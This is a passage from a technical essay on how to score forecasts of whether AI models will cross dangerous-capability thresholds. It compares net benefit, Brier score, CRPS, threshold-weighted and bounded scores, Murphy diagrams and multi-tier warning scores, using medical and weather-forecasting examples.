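A developer with one firm cut-off can benefit from ignoring how well a forecaster does away from that cut-off. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, point out that even well-calibrated probabilities can lead to poor decisions if they are imprecise near the cut-off. A developer that acts at 10% needs a forecaster who can tell 5% from 15%, and gains nothing if the forecaster can also tell 60% from 90%. But a regulator choosing forecasters for several companies would lose information it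 needs if it ignored the rest of the forecast.

### When the base rate changes

The highest possible net benefit is the base rate. A perfect forecaster would score 0.2 on the ten models, two of which crossed, but only 0.02 if one model in 50 crossed. Dividing a forecaster's net benefit by the base rate gives the share of the maximum it achieved, which is 83% for C, 50% for D and 56% for "always safeguard".

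That correction doesn't make results from one period valid in another. C caught every crossing but flagged three of the eight models that didn't cross. Suppose C keeps the same hit rate and false alarm rate in a period when only 2% of models cross. At a cut-off of 10%, C's net benefit would be 0.02 − 0.98 × 0.375/9, or −0.021, so the developer would do better never to safeguard. D would score 0.01 and become the better forecaster. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit when the average risk in a study differs from the risk where doctors will use the model.

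Another of Hoessly's papers, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026), explains that the Brier score can also change with the base rate, even when the predictions are perfect. With net benefit, though, the change reflects something the developer cares about, because a forecaster who often raises false alarms is less useful when crossings are rare.

### Forecasts that do harm

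Miscalibrated forecasts can be worse than none. The model in the table above that underestimated risk ranked patients exactly as well as the correct version, but it turned a true risk of 20% into about 8%. With a cut-off of 10%, doctors would leave those patients untreated, and the model's net benefit was 0.099, lower than the 0.111 from treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues mention a real case in which a model for prostate biopsies underestimated the risk of cancer and so did worse than taking a biopsy from every man with a raised blood test result. Overestimating risk can make a forecast worse than never acting, mostly at cut-offs above the base rate.

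Recalibration can recover much of the loss. If the forecaster in the 100-forecast example had divided every probability by three, the developer would act on only ten models at a cut-off of 8%, and the net benefit would be 0.057, compared with 0.076 for "always safeguard". Multiplying the forecasts by three would reverse the error and raise the net benefit to 0.096. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a second curve to show the most that recalibration could achieve. This curve would be useful even for forecasts that look good, because a miscalibrated model can beat both baselines and still fall well short of the net benefit it could achieve if recalibrated (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*).

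If nobody knows which way the forecasts are wrong, the developer can change its cut-off instead. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, looked for the cut-off that minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. If the probabilities could be up to 15 points off in either direction, a developer whose costs imply a cut-off of 10% should act at 5%. If they could be 20 points off, it should always act. The developer still scores the results with the original 10%, because its costs haven't changed.

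Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some cut-offs doctors would have done better without it. A version of the adjustment based on average error removed almost all of this harm. But when the researchers trained the model on plenty of data and still assumed large errors, the adjustment did more harm than good. A developer should therefore expect this kind of caution to reduce net benefit if its forecasters are better calibrated than it assumes.

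### Would a cost curve be clearer?

Computer scientists often plot the cost of errors instead of the benefit of correct decisions. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve, whose height at each cut-off is:

$$2\left[(1-p)\,\frac{\text{misses}}{N} + p\,\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}\right]$$

At a cut-off of 10%, the loss is 0.06 for C, 0.16 for "always safeguard", 0.18 for D and 0.36 for "never safeguard", which is the same order as before. Millard and colleagues prove that the two curves rank forecasters identically at any cut-off. Both curves can include the same baselines.

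The cost curve has two advantages as a graph. Zero means a perfect forecaster, so the height shows how much loss remains. The curve also stays between 0 and 2, while net benefit can fall far below zero at high cut-offs. On the ten models, "always safeguard" has a net benefit of −7 at a cut-off of 90%, and fitting that on the graph would flatten the other curves. The advantage of the decision curve is that an extra 0.01 means one more hit per 100 models at every cut-off, whereas the meaning of 0.01 on the cost curve changes with the cut-off. This probably makes the decision curve easier to explain to a board or a regulator.

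Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when averaged over several cut-offs. A decision curve holds the value of a hit constant across cut-offs, while a Brier curve does the same for the combined harm of one miss and one false alarm. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) explain why neither can be assumed constant. They imagine two groups of patients, one with a cut-off of 10% and the other 11%. Treatment makes little difference to the first group but is a matter of life and death for the second. Averaging the net benefit at the two cut-offs would give both groups equal weight. A cut-off gives only the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, so an average also needs an estimate of how much is at stake in each decision.

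### From thousands of patients to a handful of models

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are easier to score than medical forecasts in one respect. A drug can prevent the heart attack that a doctor predicted, so Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues have to define a hit as a treated person who would have had a heart attack without the drug. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests doesn't change what the underlying model can do, so the developer can still test whether the model crossed the threshold. The exception is a pause in training, which might prevent the model from crossing it.

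The number of cases is a much bigger difference. Hoessly illustrates decision curves with a heart attack trial of 41,021 patients, and Chi and Birbil use records of 150,000 borrowers. With only ten models, one outcome can overturn the result. If the model that D missed had fallen just short of the threshold, D would have a perfect record and a net benefit of 0.100. C would drop to 0.056 and "always safeguard" to zero.

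Vickers and colleagues think a choice needn't wait for statistical significance. If one bus route has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference could be chance. By the same reasoning, a developer that must choose a forecaster today should choose C. But this reasoning holds only if past results are a fair guide to future ones, which is doubtful for AI models. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, for example by repeatedly resampling the cases. Ordinary resampling treats each case as independent, so it would make ten related models look more informative than they are.

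A company's successive models share data, training methods and staff. If a new training method pushes one model over a threshold, the next will probably cross too, and a forecaster who predicted both may have had only one good insight. Later models also seldom lose abilities that earlier ones had, so once a company has crossed a threshold, further crossings are easy to predict and counting them would inflate everyone's score. If only the first crossing counts, each company has at most one per threshold.

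The costs of different decisions are also linked, but net benefit treats every hit as equally valuable and every false alarm as equally costly. Assel and colleagues list a similar assumption about patients among its limitations. A developer that builds classifiers and secures its weights for one model can reuse much of that work for the next, so C's second and third false alarms might cost far less than the first. In surgery, an unnecessary operation on one patient doesn't make the next operation cheaper. If a miss leaves the first model to cross the threshold unprotected and a thief copies its weights, protecting the next model averts less of the loss.

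## Weighting a score towards the decisions that matter

Net benefit scores a forecaster at one capability threshold and one cut-off. Net benefit, accuracy, the Brier score, absolute error and CRPS can all be derived from the regret of a single decision. They differ only in which decisions they include and how much weight they give each one. A developer can therefore build a score for its own decisions by choosing the weights.

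### The regret from one decision

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to prepare for a model that might pass level z on a capability scale. The developer's regret is the extra cost of its decision compared with acting on perfect knowledge. In the cost-loss model, regret is C for a false alarm and L − C for a miss. Dividing by L gives c and 1 − c, where c = C/L is the cost ratio.

The developer acts when p, the forecast probability of passing z, is above c. The regret is:

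$$R_{z,c} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } p > c \text{ and the result is at or below } z \\ 1-c & \text{if } p \le c \text{ and the result is above } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the cost-loss rule, so a forecaster who reports what they believe gets the lowest expected regret at every level and every cost ratio. Any weighted sum of these regrets is therefore a proper score, as long as the weights are never negative and don't depend on the forecast or the result.

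### Averaging over cost ratios gives the Brier score

Now suppose the cost ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the model falls short of z, a forecast of p causes a false alarm at every cost ratio below p. If the model passes z, it causes a miss at every cost ratio from p upwards. The average regrets are:

$$\int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

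Each is half the Brier score for that outcome, so:

$$\text{Brier score at } z = 2\int_0^1 R_{z,c}\,dc$$

Flores and colleagues credit this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and its interpretation as an average over decisions to Schervish in 1989. They state it without the factor of 2, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. The omission doesn't change any ranking, but it matters when converting a score into money. The forecaster in the 100-forecast example had a Brier score of 0.1005. If each unprotected crossing causes a loss of $100 million, the average regret is about $5 million per forecast, whereas omitting the factor of 2 would give about $10 million.

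The same example shows which cost ratios the Brier score mostly reflects:

| Cost ratio | Contribution to the Brier score |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.002 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.018 |
| 20% to 60% | 0.056 |
| Above 60% | 0.024 |

Four-fifths of the score comes from cost ratios above 20%, so a developer that acts when the forecast probability reaches 10% would learn little from the score about its own decisions.

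Log loss, another common proper score, gives more weight to extreme cost ratios than the Brier score does. Its penalty is −ln p after a crossing and −ln(1 − p) otherwise, which equals the integral of regret divided by c(1 − c). Cost ratios from 1% to 10% together get slightly more weight than those from 10% to 50%, whereas in the Brier score they get less than a quarter as much. This may suit decisions about catastrophes, where the cost ratio is often low. But a single forecast of 0% before a crossing makes the penalty infinite.

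### Adding up the levels gives CRPS

CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at every level, so it covers every cost ratio at every level:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\int_0^1 R_{z,c}\,dc\,dz$$

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, point out that the two integrals can be swapped. Adding up the regret across all levels at a fixed cost ratio gives the error of a single quantile. At a cost ratio of 50%, the developer acts at every level below the forecaster's median. It makes the wrong decision at the levels between the median and the result, with a regret of one half at each. Doubling the total gives the distance from the median to the result, which is the absolute error.

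At a cost ratio of 10%, the developer acts at every level that the forecaster gives more than a 10% chance of being passed, so its decisions depend only on the forecast's 90% quantile. The penalty is 0.1 for each point by which that quantile is too high and 0.9 for each point by which it is too low. A cautious developer that doesn't yet know where its threshold will be should therefore ask for the 90% quantile rather than the median.

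Each score covers a different set of decisions:

| Score | Capability levels | Cost ratios | Relation to average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | All | All | Twice the integral over levels and cost ratios |
| Absolute error of the median | All | 50% | Twice the integral over levels |
| Brier score | One | All | Twice the integral over cost ratios |
| Accuracy | One | 50% | 1 minus twice the regret |
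| Net benefit | One | One | Base rate minus regret/(1 − c) |

Squared error is missing because it comes from a different kind of decision. Ehm and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who can pay a fixed price for a share of a company's unknown future profits. The regret from a wrong decision is the gap between the price and the profit, so it grows with the size of the mistake. Adding up these gaps for every price between the forecast and the result gives half the squared error. Squared error would suit a developer if the harm from an unprotected model rose steadily with its score, but not one with an all-or-nothing safeguard.

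### Why the Brier score and net benefit disagree

The last row of the table follows from the definition of net benefit. The share of hits is the base rate, π, minus the share of misses, so:

$$\text{NB}(c) = \pi - \frac{\text{misses}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}\times\frac{c}{1-c} = \pi - \frac{R(c)}{1-c}$$

Here R(c) is the average regret over all N forecasts. In the 100-forecast example, the 28 false alarms and 3 misses at a cost ratio of 10% give a regret of 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.055. The net benefit is 0.15 − 0.055/0.9, or 0.089, as before.

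At any one cost ratio, the forecaster with the lowest regret has the highest net benefit. The Brier score can favour a different forecaster only because it includes other cost ratios. This explains the Brier score's failure in Assel and colleagues' lymph-node surgery example, where the two tests swap ranks at 20% and most of the range lies above that.

For a yes-or-no test whose results count as 100% or 0%, regret is a straight line in c, so its average over the whole range equals its value at c = 50%. The Brier score therefore gives the better score to the test that a surgeon would want if the operation were worthwhile only when the cancer had more likely than not spread. A 50% cut-off is far too high for a fairly harmless operation.

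### The bounded Brier score

Flores and colleagues keep the averaging but restrict it to a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b. With the factor of 2 restored, their bounded Brier score for one forecast is:

$$\frac{2}{b-a}\int_a^b R_{z,c}\,dc = \frac{(o-\tilde{p})^2 - (o-\tilde{o})^2}{b-a}$$

The outcome o is 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise. The tilde means that any value below a becomes a, and any value above b becomes b. The second term makes the best possible score zero. When the range runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives the ordinary Brier score.

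For a range of 5% to 20%, the scores are:

| Forecast | Score if the model crosses | Score if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 19% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 21% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.25 |

Forecasts of 21% and 99% get the same score because every developer in the range would act on either. The worst penalty for a miss is seven times the worst penalty for a false alarm, so the score reflects a strong preference for avoiding misses. Like net benefit, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

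When Flores and colleagues recalculated the surgical example with this range, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and the specific one 0.18, which reverses the Brier ranking. Operating on everyone scored 0.20, slightly worse than the specific test, because the average includes cut-offs near 20%, where that policy does badly.

They also tested the method on predictions of breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested cut-offs from 1.66% to 3%. One of their four models, adjusted during training for a cut-off of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. But it had the best bounded score over the disputed range, about 18% lower than the others. Moderate changes to the range did not affect this result.

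A developer can use the bounded score when it knows the cost ratio roughly. In the earlier example, a one-month delay gave a cut-off of 11%, which favoured Forecaster C, and a three-month delay gave a cut-off of 27%, which favoured Forecaster D. If the developer doesn't know how long the delay will be and considers every cost ratio between 11% and 27% equally likely, it should choose C, because the average regret is 0.057 for C and 0.081 for D.

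This average assumes that the loss from a miss stays the same and only the cost of acting varies, which Flores and colleagues list as a limitation. For dangerous capabilities, the size of the loss is often more uncertain than the cost of acting. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and an unprotected crossing would cause either $100 million or $1 billion of damage. The cost ratio c is then 10% or 1%. The regret from a miss is 0.9 or 0.99, which is almost the same, but in money it is $90 million or $990 million. Dividing the regret by c before averaging corrects this. The score remains proper because the correction depends on the cost ratio and not on what the model turns out to do.

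### Threshold-weighted CRPS

The bounded Brier score narrows the range of cost ratios at one level. The threshold-weighted CRPS instead gives more weight to some levels than others, while still covering every cost ratio. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed it as a way to emphasise part of the scale without losing propriety:

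$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

In "threshold-weighted CRPS", "threshold" means any level z. The weight w(z) sets how much the Brier score at that level counts, and a constant weight of 1 gives ordinary CRPS.

*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes several common weights. One counts only the levels in a band, another counts only those above some point, and a third uses a bell curve to emphasise one level without excluding the rest. For a capability threshold of 70, a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 5 gives level 75 about 61% as much weight as level 70, and level 80 about 14%.

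The width of the band can decide who wins. In the earlier four-model example, Forecaster A had smaller errors but B was always on the right side of the threshold. Both gave single numbers, so each error counts only for the part that lies inside the band:

| Levels that count | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 75 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 63 to 77 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 to 80 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Everything above 70 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
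| All | 3.5 | 11.5 |

A narrow band makes sense if the developer is sure that its threshold will stay at 70. As the band narrows, the score approaches the Brier score at 70. A wider band is better if the threshold might move.

Weather forecasters usually count everything above a high level, because stronger winds do more damage. For an all-or-nothing safeguard, doing this makes huge overshoots a problem again. The two models that put a 10% chance on 2,000 and 20,000 gold score 15 and 195 respectively if every level above 500 counts, but both score 2 if only the levels from 400 to 600 count.

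Focusing a score on a narrow range of outcomes makes it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Lerch and colleagues compared the best possible forecaster with one who gave the same distribution every time. The best forecaster's ordinary CRPS was 19% lower (0.46 against 0.57). When the score counted only levels exceeded by at most 5% of outcomes, the two were almost tied (0.018 against 0.019). Their tests for significant differences between forecasters generally worked no better with weighted scores than with unweighted ones.

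With only a few models to score, it is therefore safer to keep some weight on every level. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, found a similar compromise useful when training statistical models on forecasts for 124 British weather stations. Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS for the windiest 10% of conditions improved that score by about 1.3% on average, but it made ordinary CRPS 3.64% worse for one of the two types of distribution they tried. Training on ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted score kept nearly all of the improvement and made ordinary CRPS only 1.58% worse.

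### Weighting levels and cost ratios together

A developer that knows roughly where its threshold will be and roughly what acting will cost can restrict both at once. Ehm and colleagues note that weights can depend on the level and the cost ratio together, which gives a whole family of proper scores:

$$2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\int_0^1 w(z,c)\,R_{z,c}\,dc\,dz$$

The earlier forecast gave a 25% chance to a score of 60, 50% to 68 and 25% to 76, and the model scored 72. The forecast's CRPS was 3, against 4 for a forecaster who said only 68. A weighted score could count only levels from 65 to 75 and use the bounded Brier score for cost ratios from 5% to 20%.

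The first forecast gives at least a 25% chance of passing every level in the band, so the developer always prepares. The only mistakes are false alarms at the levels between 72 and 75, which total 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. The forecast of 68 leads to misses at every level from 68 to 72, which total 4 × 1.75, or 7. The first forecast is 25% better by CRPS but 89% better by the combined score, because a cautious developer needs to know about a 25% chance of a high result.

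### Weights that reward dishonest forecasts

It might seem simpler to multiply a forecaster's score by a larger number whenever a model crosses the threshold. That makes the weight depend on the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crossing is 20%, and reviewers count the Brier score five times after a crossing and once otherwise. The report with the best expected score is:

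$$p = \frac{5 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 56\%$$

A developer with a cut-off of 40% would act on this forecast but would have waited on an honest one. According to Lerch and colleagues, the forecaster's best strategy in general is to multiply the believed probability of each outcome by its weight, then rescale the results to total 100%. Scoring only the crossings is the extreme case, where every other outcome has a weight of zero.

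Wessel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a model on CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. On the windiest cases, its CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained without the weight. Over all cases, its Brier score for whether the wind would be that strong was 18% worse, because it predicted extreme winds far too often.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this problem because it weights levels on the scale, and every forecast is scored at each of those levels whatever the outcome. If a model stays below the threshold, a forecaster who gave it a high chance of crossing is still penalised for the false alarm. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the "extremist" had a better (lower) CRPS than the best forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes, 0.79 against 0.96. On the threshold-weighted score over all cases, the extremist did far worse,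 with 0.575 against the best forecaster's 0.018.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used this score in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* because some earlier comparisons had included only cases where extreme weather occurred. They first converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, ahead of the leading physics-based model. The ranking barely changed when the researchers raised the threshold for extreme weather.

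An evaluator can penalise misses more heavily by giving more weight to low cost ratios, where a miss has a much higher regret than a false alarm. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score.

### Murphy diagrams

If people can't agree on the weights, they can check whether the choice matters with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average regret against the cost ratio. For a yes-or-no event, it has the same shape as the Brier curve but is half as high. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for weather forecasts in 1977.

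Under minor technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these regrets. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. Checking for it takes only a finite number of calculations, because the difference between two curves can change direction only at a probability that one of the forecasters gave.

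In the example of 100 forecasts, the forecaster dominates someone who always gives the base rate of 15%. Their regrets are equal at cost ratios below 5% and above 60%, and the forecaster's regret is lower in between. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because their curves cross at 25%.

Dominance may be uncommon among real forecasters. Ehm and colleagues applied the method to artificial data designed to resemble a public forecasting survey, in which ten people each gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One person had the lowest regret over a wide range of cost ratios, but four others each did better than everyone else at some ratio.

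They found a clearer result for US recessions. Across 186 quarters, a panel of professional economists had lower regret at every cost ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates. The difference was statistically significant at low cost ratios, which matter most to someone who mainly wants to avoid misses. The economists did better partly because they had information from within the quarter that the model didn't have.

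One diagram covers one capability level. For a forecast of a whole distribution, a developer could draw a diagram for each threshold it might adopt, or make a grid of capability levels and cost ratios and colour each cell to show which forecaster has the lower regret. CRPS is twice the total regret over that grid, so the grid would show whether a forecaster's better CRPS comes from decisions the developer might face.

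### Who should set the weights

The people who bear the consequences should have a say in the weights, because the range of cost ratios determines whose losses count. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the developer's cut-off was 10% and the public's was 1%. Suppose the developer scores Forecaster D with the bounded Brier score for 5% to 20%. D gets 0.175 on the ten models, slightly better than the 0.2 for safeguarding everything. With a range of 0.5% to 2%, which better reflects the public's losses, D gets 0.198, much worse than the 0.02 for safeguarding everything. A regulator could require both scores, so that a company couldn't determine which option looks better by choosing the range.

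Flores and colleagues suggest setting the lower end of the range at the point below which the harm of acting outweighs any realistic benefit, and the upper end at the point above which nobody would demand more certainty before acting. This is easier than asking experts for a full distribution over cost ratios, which they may struggle to justify. For capability thresholds, the developer knows most about the costs of delay and security, while outsiders can better judge the harm to the public.

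Forecasters shouldn't be able to influence how their own scores are weighted, but some popular measures allow this. Flores and colleagues show that, for calibrated forecasts, AUC-ROC is equivalent to averaging regret over cost ratios that match the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone who mostly forecasts near 5% is scored mostly at cost ratios near 5%, while a rival who mostly forecasts 40% is scored mostly at cost ratios near 40%.

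Whoever sets the weights should publish them before the results are known, because someone who sets them afterwards can decide which forecaster wins. In the four-model example, B is the better forecaster if levels from 65 to 75 are counted, but A is better if the range is widened to 60 to 80. Forecasters also have a reason to exaggerate if they expect reviewers to focus on crossings.

Ehm and colleagues think forecasters who are paid for their work should know the scoring rule in advance, as they do in competitions on the Kaggle platform. Knowing the rule also helps forecasters decide where to spend their effort. If only levels near 70 count, they can study what separates a score of 65 from one of 75, instead of trying to predict how far the strongest models will go. When the costs are confidential or users have very different needs, Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams instead of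 a single score.

A developer that moves its threshold should keep the old weights for forecasts it has already collected and apply the new ones only to later forecasts. Otherwise, it could move the threshold from 70 to 60 after seeing the results, and A's record would go from two mistakes to none.

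## Several tiers, near misses and crossing dates

If a model reaches Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, a forecaster who predicted High was partly right, because the developer will at least have prepared the safeguards for High. A two-by-two table can't record that a forecast was partly right, how far past the threshold the model went, or whether a correct warning came early enough to be useful.

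### The FIRM score

Taggart and colleagues designed the FIRM score (for "fixed risk multicategorical") for weather warnings with several levels, partly because targets for the hit rate and false alarm ratio can lead to perverse warnings. A developer that wants to use it has to choose:

- the capability thresholds that separate the tiers
- a weight for each threshold, which sets how much it matters to be on the right side
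- a number α between 0 and 1, which makes a miss α/(1 − α) times as bad as a false alarm

The forecaster then names a tier. At each threshold, the penalty is α times the weight for a miss and (1 − α) times the weight for a false alarm. The score is the sum of the penalties over all thresholds, and lower is better.

Suppose High has a weight of 1, Critical has a weight of 4, and α is 0.9, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm:

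| Forecast | Model reaches neither | Model reaches High only | Model reaches Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| High | 0.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Critical | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

A forecaster who predicts High when the model reaches Critical is right about the first threshold but misses the second, for a penalty of 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. A forecaster who predicts neither also misses High, which adds 0.9 to the penalty.

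The best strategy is to name the highest tier that the model has more than a 1 − α (here 10%) chance of reaching. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the model reaches neither tier, 22% that it reaches only High and 8% that it reaches Critical. The chance of reaching at least High is 30%, above the cut-off, and the chance of reaching Critical is below it, so the forecaster should name High. High also has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.36, compared with 0.56 for neither and 0.44 for Critical.

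With one threshold, this is the cost-loss rule again. The cut-off 1 − α is the cost ratio, the weight is the loss L, and the penalty is the developer's regret.

The weights don't change which tier an honest forecaster should name, but they can change who has the better record. With equal weights, a forecaster who is good at predicting High and useless at predicting Critical could still have a good average, because Critical seldom comes up. When the harm from a wrong forecast is hard to estimate, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each tier by 1 divided by its base rate. If 20% of models reached High and 5% reached Critical, Critical would get four times the weight of High. But so few models have reached Critical that its base rate would be a guess, and a developer would do better to estimate the harm directly.

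### Two services with almost the same score

Taggart and colleagues tried the score on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. One service was automated, and meteorologists curated the other. The tiers were heavy rain (over 50 mm) and very heavy rain (over 100 mm), with weights of 1 and 4. They set α to 0.75, which makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm and puts the cut-off at 25%. Their tables of next-day forecasts give these totals over 78,713 forecasts:

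| | Automated service | Meteorologists |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for misses | 483.0 | 280.5 |
| Penalty for false alarms | 72.3 | 286.8 |
| Total penalty | 555.3 | 567.3 |
| Very heavy rain with no warning (of 114 cases) | 37 | 13 |
| Warnings of very heavy rain when it was not even heavy | 6 | 80 |

The difference between the totals was not statistically significant, but misses made up 87% of the automated service's penalty and only 49% of the meteorologists'. A user who cared more about misses would therefore prefer the meteorologists. If α were 0.9 and neither service had changed its warnings, the totals would be about 608 for the automated service and 451 for the meteorologists.

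The automated service would have scored 3% better by warning above 16% instead of 25%, and the meteorologists 7% better by warning above 34%. The automated probabilities were therefore too low for this purpose, and the meteorologists' were too high. Comparing the number of misses with the number of false alarms isn't enough to show such a bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns above 50% can have more misses than false alarms when events are uncommon. An evaluator who suspects a bias should check which cut-off would have scored best, as Taggart and colleagues did.

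### Discounts for near misses

The basic FIRM score gives the same penalty for a miss whether the model passed the threshold by one point or by thirty. Taggart and colleagues also offer a version with a discount for results close to the threshold. If the threshold is θ, the result is y and the discount ends at a distance d, the penalties before weighting are:

$$\text{miss: } \alpha\,\min(y-\theta,\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{false alarm: } (1-\alpha)\,\min(\theta-y,\,d)$$

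For a threshold of 70 on a hacking test, with d = 5 and α = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for missing a model that scores 71 and 4.5 for missing one that scores 75 or more. The forecaster's predicted score doesn't affect the discount. Someone who predicted 20 gets the same penalty as someone who predicted 69, because both predicted no crossing.

The discount also changes when a forecaster should warn. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of scoring 71 and an 88% chance of scoring 60. Without the discount, the forecaster should warn, because 12% is above the 10% cut-off. With the discount, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.12 × 1 ≈ 0.11 for staying silent and 0.1 × 0.88 × 5 = 0.44 for warning, so the forecaster should stay silent. If the higher score were 80 instead of 71, the expected penalty for staying silent would be 0.54, and the forecaster should warn.

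This suits a threshold that someone has set on a smooth scale of harm. Google's alert thresholds are plausibly of this kind, since they rest partly on test results and Google can move them. A model just above one is probably not much more dangerous than a model just below. Taggart and colleagues think the discounted score is often a better model of real costs than the cost-loss rule. However, the discounted score requires evaluators to record the actual result as well as the tier, and it makes the best warning rule harder to explain.

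The discount can't be used with a hard trigger. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at Critical, so an unprepared developer has to stop and build them however narrowly the model qualifies. In the example, a forecaster scored with the discount would not warn of a 12% chance of crossing, although the developer needed to act at 10%. OpenAI also defines Critical in words, so there is no scale for measuring a near miss. Near misses are easier to measure for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, because one of its tests is a doubling in the pace of progress, and a pace of 1.9 times is recognisably close.

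### Warnings that combine severity and likelihood

FIRM uses the same cut-off for every tier, so giving Critical four times the weight of High assumes that Critical safeguards cost four times as much and that an unprotected crossing does four times the damage. If the damage rises faster than the cost, Critical should have a lower cut-off than High.

Taggart and colleagues advise public warning services against separate cut-offs, because these cut-offs can produce strange advice. Suppose the cut-off is 90% for High and 10% for Critical, the weights are equal, and a forecaster gives a 16% chance to neither, 68% to High only and 16% to Critical. The chance of at least High is 84%, which is below its cut-off, but the chance of Critical is above its own. Saying "neither" or "Critical" has a lower expected penalty than saying "High", even though High only is by far the most likely outcome.

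Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, solve this by having the forecaster pick a separate likelihood category for each tier. A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood, and the UK's Met Office has used one for weather warnings for over a decade. In Taggart and Wilke's version, the warning is the highest that any of the forecaster's picks justifies.

Their risk matrix score treats each combination of a tier and a cut-off p as one decision. A false alarm costs p, a miss costs 1 − p, and the score is the weighted sum. If the cut-offs are 10% and 40% and all weights are 1, the penalties for each tier are:

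| Forecast for the tier | Model falls short of it | Model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (40% or more) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Possible (10% to 40%) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Unlikely (below 10%) | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose one forecaster calls High likely and Critical possible, and another calls High possible and Critical unlikely. If the model reaches only High, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.6. If it reaches Critical, the first scores 0.6 and the second 2.1.

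The tiers have to mean "High or above" and "Critical", rather than "High only" and "Critical". Taggart and Wilke show why with an example that has three tiers of weather and a 10% threshold for warnings. If each tier were judged separately, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme weather would trigger no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate weather and 0% for the others would. The first forecast is clearly more threatening, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, compared with 11% for the second.

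An invented flood service shows how to choose the cut-offs and weights:

| River height | Consequence | Miss compared with a false alarm | Cut-off | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | A causeway floods | Equally bad | 50% | 1 |
| Over 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 |
| Over 6 m | A third of the town is cut off | 4 times as bad | 20% | 10 |

The penalty for missing a 6-metre flood is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the penalty for a false alarm is 2. At 3 metres, the penalty for either error is 0.5. Only these three decisions affect the warning, so the service can give all the others a weight of zero. Taggart and Wilke call the result the warning score.

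They tested the scores on a million simulated days of temperatures. Forecasters with the best information averaged 0.0333 on the warning score if they used the right cut-offs, and about 0.035 if their cut-offs were 5 to 10 points too low or 10 points too high. A forecaster who used the right cut-offs but had less information averaged 0.098. In this setting, better information improved the score far more than slightly better cut-offs did. But estimates of the cost ratio for a dangerous capability could easily be wrong by more than 10 points.

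### What a wrong date costs

A forecast can also have the right tier but the wrong date. If a model reaches the tier before the forecast date, a developer that relied on the forecast has no protection in the months between. If a model reaches it later, the developer's safeguards are in place but are not needed until then.

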